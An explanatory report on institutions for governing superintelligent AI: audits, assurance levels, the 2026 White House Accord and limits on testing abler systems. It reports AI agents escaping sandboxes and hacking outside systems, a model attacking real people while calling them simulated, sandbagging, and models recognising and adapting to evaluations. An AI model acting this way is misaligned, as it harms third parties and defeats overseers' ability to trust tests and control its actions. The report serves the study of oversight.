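# Institutions for governing superintelligent AI: audits, markets and the proposed alternatives

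## What governing a superintelligent system would require

Governing superintelligence means deciding who may build and run an AI system far more capable than the people responsible for it, under what rules, and with what powers of enforcement. Governance now relies mostly on outside audits of the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, and on competition among those companies, which is supposed to reward the careful ones. Rival proposals would rely instead on state licences, a treaty, a public project or a deliberate division of power. Comparing these approaches requires some idea of what would be governed and what governing it would involve.

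### Superintelligence and the AI of 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". An AI meets this definition if it greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, regardless of what it could do to people. A legal ban needs a more direct test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as superintelligent if its abilities are so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of such systems.

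A system that outdid every scientist but had no route to physical power might meet Bostrom's definition and not MIRI's. Neither definition can be tested safely, since nobody can find out by experiment whether a system could destroy humanity. The MIRI draft therefore uses quantities that inspectors can measure instead, such as the amount of computation in a training run.

As of December 2026, no publicly known system meets either definition. The strongest models work as agents that write software, carry out research tasks and act on computer systems with limited supervision. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and carried out cyberattacks.

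AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to publish figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to the US broadcaster KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. About 30,000 agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time, but Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the measured work.

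METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and was more confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described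 signs that this might change soon. This could lead to what is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and each generation does the job better than the last.

### Alignment, technical oversight and governance

"Controlling AI" can mean different things. One is alignment, which concerns the system's goals. An automated training process sets a model's billions of numerical weights, and developers do not write its goals by hand. Scher and colleagues stress that no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

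Technical oversight concerns what operators can see and stop, regardless of the system's goals. Anthropic says it screens every action by agents on its platform before the action takes effect. According to KSL, the company screened more than a billion actions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total.

Governance concerns who may decide, under what rules, and how those rules are enforced. In the screening example, Anthropic sets the rule for what to block and chose to publish the count. Better screening software would not settle whether a private company should hold that power, who could overrule it, or what would happen if it stopped screening. Solving alignment would not settle these questions either, because a superintelligent system that faithfully obeyed one company or ruler would give that company or ruler enormous power over everybody else.

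### The five tasks

An institution that governs a dangerous technology has to observe the system, judge its risk, decide what to allow, enforce the decision, and correct mistakes. Nuclear power in the United States is a familiar example, because its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes its procedures publicly.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1977. They live nearby and have offices on site. Specialists carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, and operators report performance figures every three months. The agency compares the findings and figures with thresholds in seven safety areas, ranging from the events that can start an accident to plant security, and colour-codes the results. Green means little or no effect on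 safety, while white, yellow and red mark increasing significance and bring more intense scrutiny.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides how closely to inspect a nuclear plant and whether it may run at all, since an operator needs a licence. It enforces its rules by sanctioning licensees who break them, and it follows up significant problems until the operator has corrected them. The NRC's *How We Regulate* also describes a daily review of reported events, a search for long-term trends, and separate work on safety issues that affect more than one facility. The agency can then amend its own regulations. This part of the task is easy to overlook, but regulators also make mistakes and need a way to discover them.

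The tasks depend on one another. Good inspection achieves little if nobody can act on the findings, and an agency with strong powers to punish is dangerous if it cannot tell a safe plant from an unsafe one. METR's work at Anthropic covered only some of the tasks. METR could observe, within limits, and judge, but it had no authority to order Anthropic to do anything.

### Why an outside overseer is needed at all

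Economics gives two standard reasons to doubt that companies should be left to govern their own superintelligent systems, even though they know those systems best and have no wish to cause a disaster.

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests. Shareholders face it with managers, and patients with surgeons. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts on another's behalf, unlike the AI agents above.) With advanced AI, the problem appears twice, because the public relies on the company and the company relies on the model.

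The first of these relationships is already under strain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since the details could help other developers go faster, and METR remained free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. But readers who cannot see the redacted evidence cannot tell whether Anthropic withheld it out of prudence or convenience.

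An externality is a cost that an actor imposes on others and does not bear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion and carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and the release looks profitable. A well-informed company with no malice could reach this conclusion by correctly weighing its own costs, because other people would bear most of the damage.

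Rules can narrow that gap, and it matters whether they are voluntary or binding. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies individually adopt "common limits", and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model captures the patterns in text after the first stage of its training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presented the company's own loss curve and expressed reservations about basing a limit on loss. Kaplan agreed with the purpose, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A company that adopts such a limit voluntarily can also drop it, and has most reason to do so when a competitor is about to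 overtake it.

Aviation has binding safety rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or other product and expects the same condition in others of that design, under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002). A review board inside the agency first determines that the unsafe condition exists and needs a directive, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The directive is legally binding, even on owners who disagree with the board. The comparison with AI is fairly close in one respect, because copies of a model share its flaws, much as aircraft of one design do. A binding rule can still be a bad one, and voluntary rules can work as long as they are not burdensome to follow.

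### How superintelligence strains the picture

Nuclear regulation works under conditions that are easy to take for granted. A reactor behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is in the building. The operator's managers may hide things, but their abilities are roughly equal to the inspector's, and the regulator can hire engineers who understand the plant as well as they do.

The parties under oversight would include the superintelligent system itself, which might understand both the rules and the evidence better than its overseers. It could work out what a test was meant to detect and adjust its behaviour until the test ended. This gap in ability, called the capability asymmetry, most directly affects observing and judging. Today's models already show a milder form of the problem. Scher and colleagues point to studies in which models exploited unintended solutions to their tasks, or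 lied to users, despite their developers' best efforts. Such cases give overseers reason not to take good behaviour in a test at face value, though they do not establish that a far more capable system would deceive its overseers.

Correcting the rules after a failure presents a different problem. When something goes wrong at one nuclear plant or in one aircraft, investigators find the cause, and the NRC or the FAA changes the rules for all the others. This works only if people are still able to change the rules. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point by comparison with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a good reputation for limiting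 the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. The draft holds that the world could not allow a superintelligence breakout "even once".

If they are right, an institution has to make its most important decision before it has any record of failures to learn from. It will then sometimes forbid things that would have been safe and useful, and Scher and colleagues accept that their own proposal would mean losing some benefits.

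The pace of AI progress adds to the difficulty. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. At that rate, an 11-week review spans as much progress as about five months did before, and the company has advanced further by the time the findings appear.

### How far experts disagree

Estimates of the danger vary widely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Other estimates collected by Scher and colleagues are lower. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38%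 saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform humans at all tasks. These are personal judgements about differently worded events, and there is no record of past cases to check them against.

MIRI's researchers reply that a 10% risk would be enough, since the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. The comparison has force, but nuclear engineers can draw on decades of operating experience and the known behaviour of pumps and valves, while the 10% figure for superintelligence has no such basis. Someone who distrusts the number can reasonably distrust a policy based on it, though someone else can answer that this much ignorance is itself a reason to go slowly.

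What governance would require depends largely on whether capability rises gradually. If it does, early failures may be small enough to learn from, and ordinary regulation can grow along with the technology. If recursive self-improvement begins, people may have little time between a system they can correct and one they cannot. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Sentinel, a forecasting group, expects superhuman AI around 2028. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, who expects slower progress, objected that METR's conclusions are too hard to verify to support anything definite. Outsiders cannot resolve that disagreement because so much of the evidence is redacted.

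Some scholars think superintelligence is the wrong frame for policy because it draws attention away from the harms of existing systems and from the people and organisations that use them. A regulator concerned only with AI-assisted cyberattacks or mass surveillance would still have the same five tasks of observing, judging, deciding, enforcing and correcting, though it can expect to survive its early mistakes and learn from them.

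## How audits of AI companies work today

In an audit of an AI company, an outside body checks the company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information that the public cannot see. An evaluation is narrower because it only tests what a model can do or tends to do, and auditors can use the results as one kind of evidence. The six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

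It is less clear what those auditors will do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest design. Some of its 48 authors work for METR and other organisations that test AI models, so they have a professional interest in seeing audits spread, though much of the paper is about what auditors cannot yet do.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a company claims that its AI agents cannot reach the internet from the sandboxes where it trains and tests them. An auditor checking this claim would first agree a contract with the company that sets out which risks and which parts of the business the audit covers. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence, but not wider changes such as AI's effect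 on the economy. The sandbox claim falls under unintended behaviour. The auditor should be free to widen the scope during the audit, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its promise while the real risk lies elsewhere.

The auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. This standard can come from regulations, industry practice or the company's own policies, and it is probably the weakest part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that no criteria for frontier AI are both generally accepted and detailed enough. If the company's policy requires only reasonable care in isolating its agents, an auditor will struggle to show that the company has broken it.

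The auditor next needs access, which at a minimum means being able to send the model requests through an API, the interface that outside software uses. Deeper access might include the model's weights, versions with the safeguards removed (which show the worst case if those safeguards fail), records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. For checking the sandbox claim, the network settings and the incident log would be more useful than any amount of conversation with the model. Companies have good reason to fear leaks, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then prepare its models for them.

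Auditors then gather evidence, for example by rerunning some of the company's tests to see whether the company carried them out as described. They also attack the safeguards, ask staff whether colleagues follow the written procedure, and confirm that the system under test is the one actually in use. Ideally, they write down in advance what would count as a failure, so that they cannot adjust the criteria after seeing the results. Some models may deliberately underperform on a test (known as sandbagging), a problem that becomes harder as models become more capable.

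Before the auditor reaches a final judgement, the company can correct factual errors in the draft and supply missing context. Its objections are recorded, and an arbitrator can settle disputes that would otherwise delay the audit. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. They also say that the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, but this leaves open who should choose and pay the auditor.

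The audit report sets out the scope, what was left out and why, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the recommended fixes, and how much confidence the audit supports. The board and senior executives receive the full report, as does a regulator in some cases. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

A bad report has no automatic consequences. Companies would normally have a chance to fix problems before anything becomes public. If they don't, the auditor can refuse or lower its assurance, and customers, insurers, investors and government buyers may then react. The auditor has no power to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Brundage and colleagues propose a new oversight body that could fine auditors or remove their accreditation, modeled on the US board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. That body would discipline careless auditors but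 would not penalize AI companies for bad reports.

### Why audit the whole company

Most outside assessments of AI companies so far have done little more than test their models. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still be badly wrong about the company that built it. They call this an abstraction error, which means mistaking a part for the whole.

A frontier company runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools that may have wider permissions than anything it sells. An audit of the flagship product might find it well controlled while the company runs a riskier system that the audit did not cover. Even for the audited model, the findings may no longer hold if engineers connect it to a new tool, relax a filter or change the instructions it receives with every request, although its weights have not changed.

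A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent that makes a long series of smaller requests, none of them alarming in itself. Conversely, good controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low. Similarly, a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

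For these reasons they want the lead auditor to examine the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, including who makes the safety decisions and whether staff cut corners. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so a company that cannot account for its chips may have a model that the auditor doesn't know about.

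### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in depth, so a reader who knows only that a company "passed" cannot tell how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by the auditor's access and scrutiny. The grade describes confidence in the findings, so an auditor could in principle conclude with very high assurance that a company is dangerous. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

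| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an API, in several versions, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months at least | Part of the systems' internals, samples of logs, incident records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
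| High (AAL-3) | Several years | All models and training data, internal communications about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, given heavy investment |
| Very high (AAL-4) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of sites | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, given heavy investment |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or a glaring gap between a policy and its supporting documents, but not a system that nobody mentioned. To check the sandbox claim, the auditor would rely largely on the company's own description of its network.

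At AAL-2, the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered directly. In the areas it examines, this is enough to catch sloppiness, cherry-picked test results and procedures that staff ignore. For example, the auditor might find from incident records and log samples that agents had already escaped the sandbox. The auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

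An AAL-3 audit requires much less of that trust. Auditors stay for years, may examine anything, and review large training runs and releases as the company decides on them. Someone other than the company pays them. The auditors should detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. But Brundage and colleagues think that a party who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

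AAL-4 is meant to support conclusions that hold even against a rich and determined cheat, at the standard that states expect when they verify arms control treaties. Several independent teams would check each other, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and engineers would take some chips apart to look for tampering. This level is intended for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety.

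For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leaders, perhaps the companies that have come within three months of the best in the past year. Both recommendations are modest, since neither level is likely to uncover deliberate fraud, but they are modest for technical more than financial reasons. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion of new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so a few million dollars a year for auditors would be a very small expense.

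AAL-4 mainly lacks a way to prove that the auditor has missed nothing. Someone can switch off a safety feature in seconds, or walk out of a data centre with a model's weights on a USB stick, and an auditor has to show that neither happened. One approach is compute accounting, which tracks all of a company's computing power so that little could go to a hidden project. Another is proof of training, which would show that a given model came from the training run the company declared. Brundage and colleagues list both as areas for research.

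This is harder because the records that would prove good conduct are often full of trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but it still takes too much computation for practical use at scale. The software group OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on tests that keep each side's information hidden from the other, but they had managed this only with small models that were not in commercial use. Assurance also expires as soon as something important changes, so AAL-4 would need constant monitoring. Possible remedies include older methods, such as placing auditors inside the company, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors at nuclear plants, or rewarding whistleblowers.

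### What the law and the White House Accord require

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user. Assessments were voluntary, one-off and mostly about models. One exception was METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first AAL-1 audits. Judging by its length and access, METR's later 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, although it looked at the pace of research rather than safety itself.

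Two US states have passed laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Brundage and colleagues find that both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and omit harms such as emotional dependence. Under existing regulation, they write, companies must generally have some kind of safety and security policy, but there are few requirements for what it must achieve. They propose adding audits to such rules, and wrote in January 2026 that no mechanism existed to confirm with confidence that companies' safety claims were accurate. The public can therefore learn from a policy what a company has promised, but no outsider has to verify that staff keep the promise, that the company ran its tests as described, or that it applies the policy to every model it has.

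The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, does call for outside checks. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

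- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as in use
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and sees that repairs happen

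The internal controls must ensure, among other things, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The companies will also meet regularly to work out standards. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the audited company's own board, and the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include no duty to publish an audit or show it to a government agency.

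The Accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, met the federal task force on AI and agreed on some. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

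No date is set for the audits themselves, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines that do exist are in an awkward order, because an auditor who starts on time may begin a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. The company will then write those standards itself. The published schedule also doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a three-week review through an API and a year inside the company would apparently both count.

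### The agent incidents of 2026

The Accord's language about hacking responds to real events. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR to investigate and that METR released a detailed report in late August. One of the OpenAI cases Mascellino refers to involved a government system, Medicare, which is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own.

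*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) also cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. The incident prompted the task force's first action, and by mid-October it had told companies to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government can therefore learn of incidents after they happen, while the results of the Accord's audits, which might reveal weaknesses beforehand, go to the companies.

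These incidents support the case for auditing the whole company. They began in testing, so an audit confined to products on sale would have missed them. The weakness was partly in the safeguards meant to contain the models and perhaps partly in management. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Interviews with staff might well have uncovered those warnings, which no test of a model would have revealed.

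It is less certain that an audit would have changed the outcome. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI's executives already had the warning, and an auditor would have repeated it. The Accord's fourth layer might help, because the auditor also reports to directors who are supposed to be independent. That depends on the directors being willing to overrule the executives, and there is no record yet to judge them by.

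METR's investigation is more encouraging. An outside body gained access to a frontier AI company and published a detailed account within about two months of the disclosure. But OpenAI invited METR in after the damage had occurred, and the investigation led to a dispute directly relevant to how audits work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the three had done.

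The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that the company said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Chan, the researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered the letter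 with an internal memo and a public statement.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. A company that gives an auditor deep access needs rules about confidential information, and a well-meaning employee can break them. The episode may damage future audits even if OpenAI's account is correct. Every level above AAL-1 relies on interviews with staff across the company, and staff who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator will probably tell the next evaluator less.

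Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements on what auditors may examine and how they may use it, protected channels for whistleblowers, and a commitment from companies not to retaliate against researchers who find weaknesses. As reported, none of the Accord's four layers includes protections like these.

### The arguments over the Accord

Supporters can point out that the companies signed the Accord within three months of the Hugging Face disclosure and agreed on dates about nine weeks after that, while a new regulator would need a statute, a budget and staff with rare skills. Brundage and colleagues expect governments to have trouble hiring such people and keeping up with the technology, and they see voluntary pressure as a useful stopgap until formal rules arrive. The Accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called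 it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Voluntary checks have worked in other industries. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, certifies consumer products, and manufacturers pay for this because many buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. The comparison is weaker for an AI model that a company uses only internally, because no customer can refuse it.

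Critics say the Accord leaves the industry to police itself. Basu writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and Trump himself praised its "tremendous self-policing". Semafor calls it "nonbinding" in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies write the standards, hire the auditors and receive the reports. If an auditor found that a company's controls did not work, the board committee could accept the problem without telling any public body. The Accord also covers only six companies, none of them Chinese, and does not limit how fast they develop new models.

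Experience in other industries gives the critics good reason to worry. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns. They favour private auditors, but they also consider a purely private system inadequate and want governments to set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. The Accord is better than the arrangements of 2025 if the auditors get real access. Its most serious defect, which would be fairly easy to fix, is that companies do not have to give the findings to anyone who could act against them.

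### Which of the five tasks an audit performs

Auditors observe the system and judge its risk, as far as their access allows. They also help correct mistakes by recommending fixes, and those who work for several companies can pass on what they learn. The company still has to make the fixes, and only an industry body or a government can change the rules for other companies.

An AI company's executives and board still decide whether to train or release a model. The Accord doesn't clearly say who is responsible for enforcement. If they learned of an audit's findings, a customer might leave or an insurer might raise its price. But nobody has the power over an AI company that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over the operator of a nuclear plant.

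## What an audit can establish about a system abler than its auditors

An auditor who finds nothing wrong has learned only that they saw no problem in the cases they examined. To conclude that the system is safe, they must also assume that they examined enough cases, that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that they would have recognised a problem. These assumptions are reasonable for a lift or a set of accounts, but doubtful when the system is more capable than the auditor. Deeper access to the system only partly helps.

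### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails with the same small probability, p, each time someone uses it, and an auditor runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

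After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that could mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't establish that. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take 300 million trials without a failure.

A test of ordinary size easily misses rare behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic's screening software blocked about one agent action in 47,000. An auditor who drew 10,000 of those actions at random would have had about an 81% chance of seeing no blocked ones.

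Real tests also do not fully meet the rule's assumptions. If an auditor makes 10,000 trials by rewording 100 scenarios, the trials are not independent and may provide little more information than 100 trials, for which the limit is 3%. The trials must also resemble real use, including use by people who spend days looking for a weak point. There may be no realistic trial for the worst outcomes.

Auditors can search for failures deliberately instead of relying on random trials, and they can use AI to read records of what models have done. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had entered outside systems, and found three. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet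 access, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one transcript a minute would need more than 75 years of full-time work to review that many.

The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about. The count had risen to four because the first search had missed a whole set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, so preparing for an outside reader revealed an error that the AI search had not. When Claude reviews Claude, it may also share the blind spots of the model under review. Auditors can reduce this risk by using another company's model, and by planting known incidents in the records to measure how many the reviewer catches. Brundage and colleagues say AI could also help audits by summarising or analysing records that a company considers too sensitive to hand over.

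### Tests that a system can recognise

More trials do not help if a system behaves differently in trials, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

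That figure alone does not show that the tests are misleading, because a model might behave identically whether or not it suspects a test, a property called evaluation invariance. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic permits the model to notice tests but asks it to behave consistently anyway. The auditor therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of test cases, the auditor will measure a rate of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh of the rate in real use.

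Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the most promising way to find out, because it does not depend on taking the model's answers at face value. Anthropic has begun to use it this way. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each test transcript, and a judge model scores how far awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or whether the change is for better or worse.

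Anthropic and the UK institute both found an earlier model, Mythos 5, to be the most aggressive they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the tests. Better training would probably make the newer models safer in use too, but if they behave better because they recognize the tests, the improvement may not extend beyond them.

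Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, so failing a test is stronger evidence than passing it. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommended that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

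### Ability can be concealed but not counterfeited

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) approach the overseer's problem using mechanism design, the study of rules that give people with private information a reason to act as the designer wishes. An auctioneer can get a good price without understanding how a bidder's brain works, and they hope that an overseer can similarly manage an AI without understanding how it works. When they refer to an AI's preferences, they may mean only a consistent pattern in its choices.

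The overseer knows neither what the AI prefers nor what it can do. The problem is tractable because a system can deliberately score below its ability but cannot pass a test that is beyond it. Auditors can therefore infer a minimum level of ability from a passed test, but cannot infer a maximum from a failed one.

How much an overseer can do with that floor depends on the system's preferences. In a simple example loosely based on their model, suppose an AI agent pays an organisation's invoices. The correct payment is equally likely to be any sum from $0 to $1,000, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers to overpay by a fixed amount, called its bias. The overseer can only set a ceiling on payments.

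If the overseer knew the bias, the best ceiling would be $1,000 minus the bias or the largest payment the agent can handle, whichever is lower. With a bias of $200, the ceiling is $800 and takes effect whenever the correct sum is above $600. In those cases the agent pays anything from $200 too much to $200 too little, and the errors average out to zero. Now suppose the overseer doesn't know which of two agents it has and, before setting the ceiling, tests how large a payment the agent can handle.

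| Situation | Agent | Largest payment it can handle | Bias | Best ceiling if the overseer knew both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agents are less biased | Weaker | $600 | $300 | $600 |
| | Stronger | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
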